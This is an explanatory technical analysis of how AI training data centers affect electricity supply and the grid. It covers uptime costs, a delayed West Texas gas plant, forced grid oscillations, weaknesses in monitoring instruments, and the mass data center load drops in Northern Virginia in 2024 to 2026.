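Even a very short power failure can be expensive if it stops a training job:

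cost of a stop = value of computing per minute × (outage + restart time + work since the last checkpoint)

If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. With another three minutes to restart, a one-second outage wastes about $90,000 of computing at $5,000 a minute. If the GPUs are rented, the customer may bear that loss, because the GPUs are still running while they repeat the work.

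### What 99.999% and 80% uptime mean

Small differences in uptime percentages can mean very different amounts of lost time:

| Uptime | Time lost in a year | Rent lost on 100,000 GPUs at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | $26,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | $2.6 million |
| 90% | 36.5 days | $263 million |
| 80% | 73 days | $526 million |

The 80% figure comes from the unnamed financier Malik interviewed. Her article doesn't say how many sites the figure covers, how their uptime was measured, or how much of the lost time was due to power swings.

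The definition matters because a data center can have power while its training job is stopped. An electricity supplier could have recorded 100% uptime throughout Meta's 54-day Llama 3 job, which was interrupted 466 times. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the interruptions took up less than 5.4 days in total, or at most about 17 minutes each on average. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused more than half of the unexpected interruptions.

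If the financier meant useful computing time, 80% would be worse than Meta's result but not astonishing for a new site. If the financier meant that the sites had no power for 73 days a year, that would be an extraordinary failure.

The number could also reflect normal operation. Newkirk and colleagues cite measurements showing that servers draw 70 to 80% of their maximum rated power on average during large training runs. The 100 MW example site averages 75 MW without any downtime, so someone judging it by its electricity use could mistakenly conclude that it was idle a quarter of the time.

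Brief outages can waste training time even when the power supply is very reliable. Ten one-second outages a year would fit easily within the 99.999% target, but if each one stopped the job and wasted 18 minutes, the GPUs would lose three hours of useful work.

### The West Texas delay

The clearest example of a delay in Malik's article is the 2.67 GW campus in West Texas, where Joulent and Chevron plan to build a gas plant for a Microsoft data center. Joulent's chief executive, Chris James, attributed the delay from 2027 to 2028 to extra engineering time.

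Older announcements confirm that the date moved. In January 2025, before choosing a site, Chevron (2025) and its partners aimed to start supplying power by the end of 2027. That November, Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) reported that the West Texas plant would operate in 2027 and that Chevron expected to make its final investment decision early in 2026. By June 2026, Chevron expected to decide by the end of the year. *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026), published two days after Malik's article, gave 2028 as the start date, with supply increasing through 2031.

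The reason for the delay is less certain. In Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, presented 2028 as Microsoft's time frame and said that buying turbines early had been critical to meeting it. He didn't describe the project as late. In July, Latitude Media reported that Joulent still had to finalize a construction contract, secure air permits and arrange financing. In Chevron's *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call* (2026) on 31 July, executives said that permitting and construction planning were still under way.

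Any of these steps could have delayed the project even if there was no reliability problem. The investment decision alone slipped by most of a year, which could explain the new start date. But unfinished engineering may have been one reason Chevron hadn't made the decision. James's link to Microsoft's 99.999% requirement appeared only in the first version of Malik's article.

His explanation is technically plausible, because the plant will start without a grid connection and has to provide its own backup until it gets one. According to RBN Energy, it will begin with 12 smaller turbines, add seven larger ones later and connect to the Texas grid in 2030 or 2031.

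Suppose each of the 12 turbines is available 97% of the time and they fail independently. If the site needs eight turbines to carry its full load, it will have enough power about 99.998% of the time, just short of the 99.999% target. It would exceed the target if it needed only seven, leaving five as spares.

Power swings could make even five spares inadequate, because turbines of the same model that experience the same swings may crack at about the same time. Boland told Argus Media that batteries would absorb fluctuations in the data center's demand and stabilize the system when load changed suddenly or a generator tripped. Joulent was therefore planning for swings before Malik's article appeared, although that doesn't show that the swings caused the delay.

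### Is it worth waiting for better engineering?

A delay usually costs less than an outage of the same length. If Microsoft knows that power will arrive late, it can order the GPUs later or install them elsewhere, whereas an outage leaves expensive chips idle. A rough calculation shows when extra engineering time pays for itself:

operating time needed to recover the delay = length of the delay ÷ improvement in uptime

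If a one-year delay raises uptime from 80% to nearly 100%, the site recovers the lost computing time after about five years. If uptime would have been 95% without the delay, recovery takes about 20 years, the full length of Microsoft's power contract. The calculation treats an hour of computing in 2032 as equal to one in 2027, but AI companies usually want computing power as soon as possible.

Newkirk and colleagues show how strongly this preference for speed can affect a developer's choices. They compared several ways to power an AI data center, including a grid connection, on-site gas turbines, and solar panels with batteries. Solar and batteries on a direct-current system were rarely the cheapest source of energy, but they had the lowest cost in 85% of US locations once the researchers counted the computing lost while waiting for power. That share fell to 55% if developers could build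 gas plants faster. The same pressure could lead a developer to skip months of testing, even if that made the site less reliable.

Many data center projects are late for reasons unrelated to power swings. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for gas turbines and more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. Blum writes that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas is moving more slowly than planned and that three other huge Texas proposals have no customers yet, but doesn't attribute either problem to power quality. The West Texas project is the only one named in Malik's article with a delay linked to reliability.

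### The cost of running GPUs more slowly

Uptime figures don't include some losses, such as the cost of limiting GPU power as a precaution. Oracle notes that a cloud provider may absorb that cost, or its customers may pay more or get less performance.

Oracle warns that even a 5% slowdown is expensive in a run that lasts hundreds of days. If a 200-day run on 100,000 GPUs takes 5% longer, the extra ten days add $72 million in rent at $3 per GPU per hour. Over a full year, a 5% loss of computing equals about 18 days of downtime. A site could meet the 99.999% uptime target and still lose 5,000 times as much computing as that target allows.

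The effect of a power limit varies, since chips usually become more efficient at lower power. Meta benefited from running more GPUs at reduced power, but it had planned its data center around that choice. An operator that suddenly has to limit its existing GPUs can't install thousands more to compensate.

Oracle's article also promotes the company's software for smoothing power. It doesn't report how many jobs ran at reduced power, for how long, or how much computing they lost. The $72 million figure illustrates how expensive such a slowdown could be and is not a documented loss.

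### Lenders and investors

Lenders care about uptime because loan payments stay the same when revenue falls. For example, a data center with expected annual revenue of $100 million, operating costs of $20 million and loan payments of $60 million would have $20 million left. If it ran only 80% of the time and its revenue fell in proportion, it would have nothing left. A few more days of downtime would leave it unable to make its loan payments without extra money from its owners.

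The financier who gave Malik the 80% figure said low uptime could hurt investors in certain projects within 12 to 24 months (August 2027 to August 2028) if nobody fixed it. The article doesn't identify a project that has already missed a loan payment because of power swings.

Contracts determine who loses money. Microsoft's agreement is "take-or-pay", so it must pay for the plant's capacity even if it doesn't use all the electricity. That protects Chevron if Microsoft's GPUs are idle for reasons unrelated to the plant, but such contracts don't usually protect a supplier that fails to deliver. Chevron told investors it expected returns in the mid-teens from the project, but a plant that repeatedly broke down might earn much less.

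Concerns about reliability haven't stopped investment. In early July, a month before Malik's article, Latitude Media reported that National Grid's commercial arm was investing $1.75 billion for a 35% stake in Joulent, which implies a $5 billion valuation. Boland said National Grid would also bring experience with the complex electrical connections between the plant and the data center.

### Depreciation and insurance

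Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its expected life. If a $10 million battery lasts one year instead of ten, its annual cost rises from $1 million to $10 million. A shorter GPU life would add much more. At $30,000 each, 100,000 GPUs cost $3 billion, or $600 million a year over five years. If they last only four years, the annual cost rises by $150 million.

Malik mentions doubts about how quickly GPU racks lose value, but doesn't attribute this to power swings. A working GPU can lose much of its value when a better chip becomes available. The short-lived smoothing features in some Nvidia racks are a more direct example of a cost from power swings, but Oracle doesn't say how much replacing them costs.

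Insurance may cover less of the damage than owners expect. Policies for machinery typically cover sudden breakdowns but exclude gradual wear. A fatigue crack can grow for months before the part suddenly breaks, so an owner and an insurer could reasonably disagree about which kind of failure it was. Malik's article doesn't report any insurance claims or higher premiums from power swings.

Insurance that replaces lost income usually requires physical damage and starts paying only after a waiting period. Owners would therefore probably bear the cost of short outages, nuisance trips and GPUs running at reduced power.

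## Can repeated swings disturb the wider grid?

Sreemant Roy of Schneider Electric told Malik that data centers can cause oscillations that damage equipment elsewhere on the network. A single 50 MW swing barely moves the frequency of a large grid, but repeated swings can have a much larger effect if they match one of the grid's natural rates of oscillation.

### Natural frequencies and damping

Transmission lines connect generators somewhat like springs connect weights. If the generators in one region get slightly ahead of those in another, more power flows toward the lagging region. This slows the leading group and speeds up the lagging one, usually by too much, so the two groups swing back and forth against each other.

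Heavy groups of generators joined by long lines swing slowly. Choukse and colleagues place oscillations between distant parts of a grid below 1 hertz, and those between neighboring units or plants at about 1 to 2.5 hertz. Turbine shafts can twist back and forth at frequencies of about 7 hertz and above, which can cause fatigue.

NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) lists the main grid-wide frequencies for the three large US grids:

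| Grid | Dominant natural frequencies | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.16–0.33 hertz | 3.0–6.3 seconds |
| Western | 0.24–0.42 hertz | 2.4–4.2 seconds |
| Texas | 0.60–0.75 hertz | 1.3–1.7 seconds |

NERC recommended that turbine controls avoid timers that repeat at these frequencies. AI developers choose the length of a training step for other reasons, and the resulting power swings can easily repeat at the same frequencies. The 100 MW example, at 0.40 hertz, would be inside the western grid's range. Dominion's pulsing data center is on the eastern grid, and its most common frequency, 0.2 hertz, is inside that grid's range.

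How strongly the grid responds depends largely on the damping ratio, ζ, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away once nothing drives it. At a ratio of zero it never does, and at 1 the system returns to rest without overshooting. At 5%, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before. (Choukse and colleagues call values much greater than 1 desirable, which doesn't fit this standard definition. NERC considers a grid oscillation with a ratio of 12.9% well damped.)

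For a single natural frequency, a steady pulse produces a larger response than a very slow change of the same size by this factor:

amplification = 1 ÷ √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

In this formula, r is the frequency of the pulse divided by the natural frequency. When the two match, r is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (2ζ). With 5% damping, the amplification is then 1 ÷ (2 × 0.05), or 10. If the pulse is 10% faster than the natural frequency, the amplification drops to about 4. At twice the natural frequency, the response is a third of what a slow change would cause.

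At 5% damping, the oscillation takes about ten cycles to approach its full size. That is less than a minute at most of the frequencies in the table, while a training job can run for weeks. But irregular training steps weaken the resonance, as they do in a turbine shaft. The effect also depends on where the pulse occurs, since the same pulse may strongly drive a particular oscillation from one location and hardly affect it from another.

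### The Florida oscillation of January 2019

A faulty power plant provided a large-scale test of this kind of resonance. On 11 January 2019, a bad connection in a voltage sensor caused the controls of a steam turbine in Florida to register far less electrical output than the steam should have produced. Such a mismatch normally means that a turbine is about to spin too fast, so the controls shut the valves that supply its steam. Output fell, the apparent mismatch disappeared and the valves reopened. The cycle repeated about every four seconds.

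The turbine's output swung by around 200 MW from peak to trough for 18 minutes. The swings had a frequency of 0.25 hertz, which matched a natural frequency of the eastern grid, and power swings of about 50 MW appeared as far away as New England. Grid operators noticed the oscillation quickly but couldn't tell where it came from, and the hotline between their control rooms was out of order. The oscillation stopped when a superintendent at the plant decided to shut the turbine down. The operators confirmed the source only several hours later.

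NERC gives three conditions for a strong resonance. The source's frequency must be close to that of a natural oscillation of the grid, that oscillation must be poorly damped, and the source must be at a location that participates strongly in it. The Florida turbine met the first and third conditions, but the damping ratio was 12.9%. At that ratio, the simple formula gives an amplification factor of 3.9. With 5% damping, the factor would have been 10, and the swings in New England might have reached about 130 MW.

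A forced oscillation from Georgia in November 2016 had less effect. Its frequency of 0.7 hertz was close to one of the grid's natural frequencies, 0.67 hertz, and many generators in the Tennessee Valley oscillated. But according to a presentation published by NASPI (2018), the resonance was mild because the source was in a place where it could not strongly excite the natural oscillation, which was also well damped.

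A training job whose demand falls by half would have to peak at 400 MW to match the Florida turbine's 200 MW swing. Some data centers are now large enough to draw that much. The swing that Dominion traced to a data center was only 10 to 15 MW, 5 to 8% as large as Florida's.

The 2019 event caused no serious disruption, and it was too mild to fit any category in NERC's process for analyzing events. But the oscillation kept growing elsewhere on the grid even though the turbine's swings stayed the same size. At one 230,000-volt substation, the voltage swings doubled from about 4,000 to 8,000 volts. NERC couldn't explain the growth, so the 18-minute event may have been too short to show how large the oscillation could become.

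### Fast oscillations recorded at data centers

Utilities and data center operators have also recorded much faster oscillations, and the documented cases come from power electronics rather than the rhythm of training. A server's power supply is designed to draw constant power. If the voltage falls by 1%, it draws about 1% more current, which pulls the voltage down further. An ordinary heater, by contrast, draws less current when the voltage falls, which helps damp oscillations. Thousands of power supplies or a few large UPS units can therefore remove damping from the surrounding network, especially if their control settings are poorly matched to it.

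Dominion recorded an oscillation of this type, at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz, that lasted about two hours and came from an area with many data centers. According to Cheerla's summary of the investigation, engineers found that a natural oscillation at 10 to 11 hertz had gradually lost its damping, then settled into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of roughly constant size. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units caused the oscillation.

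A voltage sag that recurred once a second had set off the oscillation. Cheerla treats the sag as an outside disturbance and doesn't identify its source, so a pulsing load may have caused it. The 14.7 hertz oscillation itself was still a fault in the power electronics. It was in the frequency range of turbine shafts, and two hours at that rate is more than 100,000 cycles.

Meta had a similar problem inside one of its data centers in 2017, years before it trained Llama 3. Instruments at a switchboard and a rack picked up components at 49 and 71 hertz, which Cheerla attributes to a resonance between the servers' power supplies and the building's electrical network. Both frequencies are 11 hertz away from the grid's 60 hertz. This suggests a single oscillation at 11 hertz, because a 60 hertz wave that grows and shrinks 11 times a second contains components at 49 and 71 hertz. If so, Meta's oscillation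 was close to the frequency at which Dominion's began.

These cases show that data centers can disturb a network without running any AI training. Software that smooths training power would not necessarily have prevented them, since the natural remedy is to change the control settings or the equipment. Cheerla's summaries mention no damage to a turbine or other equipment in either case, so the cases support Roy's claim that data centers can cause oscillations but not his claim about damage.

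### Two simulation studies and the loads they assumed

Nobody has published a recording of AI training causing a wide-area oscillation, so researchers rely on simulations to estimate the risk. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) added seven 1 GW data centers to a 179-node model of the western US grid, where together they made up 11.5% of demand.

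Ko and Zhu used a mathematical model of the load rather than a recording. They held 80% of each data center's demand steady and let the other 20% represent AI work. One large job accounted for 90% of that AI work, and its power fell by 30% on average when it switched from computing to exchanging results. This works out to a swing of about 54 MW at each site, or just over 5% of its capacity. This cycle repeated at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz, with random variation in the length of its steps. Ko and Zhu based the timing and the fall in power on published measurements, but the 90% share was an educated estimate that nobody had measured directly. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta reviewed the load profiles and found them consistent with their experience.

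Even these modest swings made the frequency at some generators oscillate by up to about 0.2 hertz from peak to trough. Halving the generators' inertia raised this to more than 0.4 hertz. With the lower inertia and data centers three times as large, it reached about 0.5 hertz.

Those figures are probably too high for a healthy grid. The western model already had unstable natural oscillations at 0.852, 1.06 and 1.44 hertz, which would grow after any small disturbance, even without a data center. Grid operators try hard to avoid that condition. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable plants, inertia fell to its lowest level, but the oscillations became smaller than in the original case because the unstable natural oscillation near 1 hertz had disappeared. A match between the data center's frequency and the grid's therefore mattered more than low inertia.

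Ko and Zhu also tested a 140-node model of the northeastern grid with three data centers. The largest frequency swing was about 0.1 hertz. An earlier study by You, Lou and Yang found a swing of only 0.015 hertz in a 140-node model of the same region. The difference shows how much the size of the swing depends on the assumed load and the condition of the grid.

Krajacic and colleagues studied how large a demand swing a grid could tolerate before becoming unstable. Their September 2026 study includes recorded data center demand profiles, but its simulations use a perfectly regular square wave instead. The smallest of their three test grids has one 150 MW data center among 1,500 MW of demand. They deliberately made some versions weak, meaning their voltage moved a lot when demand changed.

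At the natural frequency, the weakest version survived a swing of 140 MW from peak to trough but collapsed at 160 MW. The natural oscillation had a damping ratio of almost 25%, so a conventional stability check would have found nothing wrong. Two stronger versions of the grid withstood the same 160 MW swing. Krajacic and colleagues then cut the generator's damping setting to a tenth of its original value in the weakest version:

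| Frequency of the pulse | Largest swing tolerated with reduced damping |
|---|---|
| Equal to the natural frequency | About 82 MW |
| 10% lower | About 149 MW |
| 10% higher | About 273 MW |

An 82 MW swing around an average of 150 MW means demand alternates between 191 and 109 MW, a 43% drop. A drop of that size is well within the range operators have measured at the racks. The less plausible assumptions are that the grid is very weak and that the pulse stays exactly at the grid's most sensitive frequency.

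The study's second test grid had a natural oscillation near 0.6 hertz, with damping of about 4.2%. Even a job pulsing at 0.2 hertz excited this oscillation, through the component of its power swings at three times that frequency, but less strongly than a job pulsing at 0.6 hertz did.

In a larger grid with 14 generators, Krajacic and colleagues pulsed the power demand of two data centers in the same area at the same frequency. When the two pulsed in step, they roughly doubled the voltage oscillation that one caused alone. When they pulsed half a cycle apart, they canceled all but about 3% of it. Unrelated computing jobs would usually pulse at slightly different frequencies and drift in and out of step, so a utility can't count on the cancellation.

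Cheerla's review found that almost all simulations of such oscillations use synthetic loads or loads derived from computer activity logs. It also found no model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance that hadn't been used to fit it. The simulations are good evidence of which conditions are dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how often those conditions occur.

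### What grid instruments can miss

Utilities' instruments can't detect every oscillation, so the lack of recorded ones is not fully reassuring. But phasor measurement units work well between 0.1 and 2 hertz, the range of grid-wide oscillations. If a training job caused an oscillation in that range across a large region, it would be hard to miss, as the one caused by the Florida turbine was, although finding the source could take hours. The absence of any such public case is therefore meaningful evidence that none has occurred.

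Phasor units can misreport faster oscillations, as an example from PNNL shows. In October 2024, a phasor unit in Texas showed power at a large cryptocurrency-mining site oscillating by 25 MW at about 7.5 hertz. A fault recorder at the same place, which sampled the electrical wave 20 times per cycle, showed that the real oscillation was 50 MW at about 23 hertz.

The error had two causes. The unit sent 30 readings a second, which is enough to represent oscillations only up to 15 hertz. Faster oscillations appear at a false, lower frequency, so one at 23 hertz shows up at about 7 hertz. Phasor units also filter out anything far from the grid's normal frequency, which makes fast oscillations look smaller in the readings. More frequent readings solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

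Such a reading could badly mislead an engineer looking for the cause of a cracked shaft, because the real frequency might match a natural frequency of the shaft when the false one does not. Kaustav Chatterjee, a PNNL engineer who worked on the study, warned that phasor units can give an "optimistic view of system reliability". False readings also make it harder to enforce the oscillation limits that some utilities have introduced.

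Recording the full electrical wave avoids both errors, but it requires thousands of samples a second, and few utilities can send and store that much data continuously. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) presents PNNL's recommended compromise, which the lab studied with funding from the US Department of Energy. Phasor units would continue to monitor slow oscillations, and waveform recorders would monitor fast ones. In one version, a computer at the substation analyzes the waveforms and sends only a summary to the control room.

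### Flicker and harmonic distortion

Power swings can also cause flicker, a repeated change in voltage that makes lights brighten and dim. It needs no resonance. When a data center draws more power, the resistance of the lines lowers the voltage nearby, and when demand falls the voltage recovers. Yan, Joswig-Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers*, use a simple approximation for local networks:

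change in voltage = line resistance × change in power

Suppose the full load of a 10 MW data center lowers the local voltage by 4%. If its demand halves, the voltage rises by 2%, then drops again when computing resumes. Yan and colleagues point out that conventional voltage controls respond only after the voltage has changed, so stronger controls shorten the disturbance without reducing its peak. Neighbors might notice their lights changing in brightness, but the effect fades quickly with distance. People are most sensitive to flicker at about nine cycles a second, much faster than the usual power swings during AI training.

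Harmonic distortion concerns the shape of the electrical wave. Ideally it is a smooth curve that repeats 60 times a second, but power electronics can draw current in uneven pulses. This adds components at multiples of 60 hertz, such as 180 and 300 hertz. Engineers usually express the total as:

total harmonic distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

V₁ is the voltage at 60 hertz, and the other terms are the voltages at its multiples. Distortion can overheat motors and transformers. It can occur even when a data center's demand is steady, so it is not evidence of power swings.

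Bloomberg reported in December 2024, before Malik's article, on its analysis of readings from Whisker Labs' home sensors. It found that more than three quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, disputed the accuracy of Whisker Labs' findings and the assumptions behind them.

Proximity alone is weak evidence that data centers cause the distortion. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers almost 8,000 square miles, and data centers tend to cluster near large cities, which have many homes, factories and other sources of distortion. The three-quarters figure needs to be compared with the share of all sensors inside those circles. Measurements at the data centers' own grid connections would be a better test. Even if the analysis was right, it concerned distorted power in homes and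 provides little evidence about whether AI training can make generators swing against one another.

### Could power swings cause a blackout?

Krajacic and colleagues say that oscillations from AI workloads could cause blackouts. An oscillation contributed to a blackout on 10 August 1996, after several transmission lines had failed in the western US. It swung at about 0.25 hertz and grew until it helped split the grid and cut off about 7.5 million customers. It grew without a pulsing load because the weakened grid had lost its damping.

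For training to start a similar sequence, a large job's power draw would have to pulse close to one of the grid's natural frequencies, in a sensitive location, while damping was poor. The swings would then have to grow enough for protective equipment to disconnect lines or generators, which would weaken the rest of the grid further. Measurements show that training power does pulse in the right frequency range and that a 200 MW source can make the whole eastern grid oscillate. But there is no public recording of a training job causing a grid-wide oscillation, let alone a blackout.

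Swings of the size utilities have recorded so far therefore look unlikely to black out a large grid. They could more plausibly cause trouble in a weak part of the grid, particularly if a line failure leaves a large data center connected through a single remaining line, as happened at Dominion. The main reason for caution is the size of the data centers now being planned. If one job filled a 1 GW campus and its demand fell by half in every step, the load would swing by 500 MW. That is two and a half times the swing of the Florida turbine, and it could continue for weeks.

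## Why do data centers drop off the grid all at once?

The largest sudden changes in data center demand are load drops, which begin with a short circuit on a power line. On 22 July 2026, a load drop in Virginia took about 3,800 MW off the grid, more than 250 times the 10 to 15 MW swing that Dominion traced to a data center in the same state.

### From a short circuit to backup supply

A short circuit draws a huge current, which pulls down the voltage across the surrounding network. How much voltage a data center has left depends on where it is:

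share of normal voltage left = Z₂ ÷ (Z₁ + Z₂)

Z₁ is the impedance (opposition to alternating current) between the power sources and the data center's connection, and Z₂ is the impedance between that connection and the fault. If the two are equal, half the voltage is left. Voltage drops most at sites near the fault, but a fault on a major line can affect dozens of sites at once.

Circuit breakers then disconnect the faulted line, and the voltage recovers. This usually takes a few cycles of the alternating current, but a UPS can respond sooner. Its settings derive from an industry guideline on the voltages that computers should tolerate. Cheerla reports that planners who don't know a site's settings are advised to assume that it switches to backup supply when the voltage stays below 70% of normal for 20 milliseconds. The breakers in the Virginia cases needed at least 33 milliseconds, so data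 centers can switch to backup even when the breakers work perfectly.

Owners have good reason to choose cautious settings, because switching to a battery has very little downside for them, while a power failure can destroy hours of computing. When they switch, the grid operator has to deal with the surplus power.

The surplus generation raises the frequency, and surplus reactive power raises the voltage. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that builds magnetic fields and then returns to the circuit. Lines use it up roughly in proportion to the square of the current, so they use much less when demand disappears. But the capacitor banks that utilities connect to hold up the voltage under heavy load keep supplying reactive power until somebody disconnects them.

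### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Many line faults disappear once the power has been off for a moment, so utilities set their breakers to reconnect a line automatically, which is called reclosing. The breakers at each end of this line reclosed three times, not always together, and each time the fault was still there. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, reports six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds, with the voltage at 25 to 40% of normal.

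About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centers, and utility equipment hadn't disconnected any of it. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC considered neither level a threat to reliability, but warned that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator, not for a similar loss of demand.

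### Why some sites leave on the third dip

Data center owners told NERC that some of their controls count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays on it until staff switch it back. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

Counting dips makes sense for a single site, because each one uses a little of the battery's charge and may disturb the cooling system. Several in a row also suggest that the supply is about to fail, and an owner would rather start the generators while the battery is still full. But the same dips affect neighboring sites, so all those with a limit of three reach it at the same moment.

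How a data center's controls count voltage dips can determine whether it drops off the grid. One site in Ohio experienced four dips below 90% of normal voltage and didn't reduce its demand, because its controls counted them differently. Some owners have since changed their settings. Cheerla gives the example of counting only dips that fall below 85% of normal and last more than six cycles, or 100 milliseconds. None of the six dips in July 2024 would have counted under that rule.

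The dips on 17 February 2025 wouldn't either, if they all lasted about as long as the 5.9 cycles that Cheerla lists for that event. Demand fell at 18 Virginia substations that day, again mostly after the third dip. Cheerla puts the loss at about 1,800 MW, while PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern US, puts it at about 1,500 MW. A longer minimum duration therefore looks like a cheap way to prevent some load drops, although it wouldn't help at a site that drops off the grid because a single dip is too deep.

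### Why the return can take seconds or hours

How quickly demand comes back depends mainly on the type of backup supply and on whether staff have to reconnect it by hand:

| Situation | Usual return to the grid |
|---|---|
| A battery UPS bridges one brief dip | Soon after the voltage recovers |
| The site has started its backup generators | After their minimum running time, about 20 to 30 minutes |
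| The UPS uses a flywheel and a diesel engine | Usually when staff switch it back |
| A dip counter has reached its limit | When staff switch it back, sometimes hours later |

The recorded events show the same range. Much of the 1,300 MW of demand that dropped off the grid in Virginia on 19 June 2025 returned within a minute, while a drop of about 540 MW in May 2025 lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

Data centers that reconnect quickly can disrupt the grid. If 1,500 MW of demand comes back at once, generators suddenly have to supply it, and frequency and voltage fall. NERC therefore advises grid operators to agree on reconnection ramp rates with large customers.

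### The record drop of 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation with slides from PJM and Dominion, lists overheating from improperly tightened bolts as the apparent cause. The breakers cleared the short circuit within two to three cycles each time, as they should.

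It is common to describe this as a load drop after a single, correctly cleared fault. That is true of the line, but reclosing again produced a series of dips, and their timing was almost identical to that of 2024:

| Event | Seconds after the first fault, 2024 | Seconds after the first fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic reclose fails | 0.5 | Within about a second |
| Second reclose fails at one end | 16 | 16 |
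| Second reclose fails at the other end | 21 | 21 |
| Third reclose fails at one end | 76 | 76 |
| Third reclose fails at the other end | 82 | 81 |
| Main load drop | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
| Second load drop | None reported | 91 (1,099 MW) |

Dominion logged the main drop in 2026 a few seconds after the third and fourth dips. That fits sites that count to three, though Dominion's preliminary findings don't say how many of them did so. The 2,970 MW may also explain why Texas RE gives a total of roughly 3,000 MW. (Adding the second drop makes 4,069 MW, more than the usual total of 3,800 MW, perhaps because some sites had already started to return.)

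PJM and Dominion attribute the second drop to high voltage. When the first group of data centers disconnected, the voltage rose on the lines that had supplied them. Data centers protect their servers against high voltage as well as low, so others then disconnected too. This could in principle continue, since each site that disconnects raises the voltage for the rest. In this case, capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and Dominion connected two reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Generators near the data centers also absorbed some of it.

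High voltage may not be the only cause. Dominion logged the second drop ten seconds after the last failed reclose, so some sites may have been responding to the final two dips. PJM's readings, however, show demand already down by almost 3,800 MW at 7:56:45, 40 seconds before the fifth dip. If that time is right, most of the drop came before the final two dips. Synchronized recordings from individual sites would show whether those dips contributed.

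The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, 0.092 hertz above normal. Hossain and colleagues use a deviation of 1.5 hertz, about 16 times as large, as the limit for protecting turbine blades. The surplus power flowed to neighboring regions, and PJM's net exports jumped from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, although the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

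The same loss would have disturbed a small grid far more. In Ireland, faults between 2022 and 2025 removed at most 387 MW of data center demand at a time, yet the grid's frequency changed by as much as 0.26 hertz per second, according to Cheerla. One of these faults removed 52% of the country's connected data center load.

Even in Virginia, the next drop could be larger. According to Dominion's figures, the two main clusters of data centers have a maximum demand of about 4,250 MW in Loudoun County and about 2,190 MW in Prince William County. The clusters may not peak at the same time, but together they could draw well over the 3,800 MW that dropped off the grid in July.

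Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centers were disconnecting too early. He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose power electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members responded in 2019 with voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants. The comparison is useful but incomplete because, unlike a wind farm, a data center that stays connected risks its customers' work as well as its own equipment.

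### Why planners didn't see it coming

Grid planners simulate new connections before construction. For each large customer, they need a load model, a set of equations that predicts how demand responds to changes in voltage or frequency. If planners assume that a data center stays connected during a voltage dip, the simulation won't show the surplus power that results when the data center disconnects.

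Malik's article cites a NERC report from September (presumably 2025), which found that about three quarters of the load models for 33 GW of data centers were inadequate. This means planners can't rely on the models to predict whether those data centers would disconnect, not that three quarters of them would.

NERC's 2025 *State of Reliability* report, quoted by the American Public Power Association, also says current models do not portray these loads accurately. ESIG's *Large Load Modeling for Dynamic Studies* says existing models can't capture their disconnections. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for such customers, based on their replies to a NERC alert in 2025.

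The electronic part of the widely used "composite load model" treats a data center as a constant power demand that switches off below a certain voltage. When the voltage recovers, part of the demand returns immediately. The model has no delays and doesn't count earlier dips, so it couldn't reproduce a site that disconnects on the third dip and stays off the grid for hours. NERC's technical reference warns that the model's results are too optimistic.

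A newer model, PERC1, adds timers and a gradual return. NERC now tells planners to use it or something at least as good, but Cheerla found no published study that fitted it to a measured data center event.

The errors can go in either direction. During a fault in the western US, a data center of about 200 MW stayed connected while its voltage fell to half the normal level. Its current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, as expected from power supplies that draw constant power. The standard data center model did not reproduce this. In a separate comparison, the composite model's default settings gave current errors of 112% during a deep voltage dip and 22% during a shallow one. Adjusting the settings to each event cut the errors to 9% and 6.6%.

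The improved figures don't show that the model can predict a new event, because engineers can make a model with enough adjustable settings fit an event that has already happened. A harder test is to choose the settings before a new event and see whether the model predicts it. Cheerla calls fitting a past event calibration and predicting a new one validation, and found no model of a specific data center that had passed validation.

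That is strong evidence of a gap in the public record, though it doesn't prove that no such test exists. Cheerla was the only person who judged the 160 documents, and owners or utilities may have done private tests. But the grid operators whose procedures Cheerla examined don't require anyone to compare the submitted model with the site's measured response, so they have little reason to expect such a comparison. Ireland's grid operator even uses data centers' own model data when it calculates a cap on their total demand.

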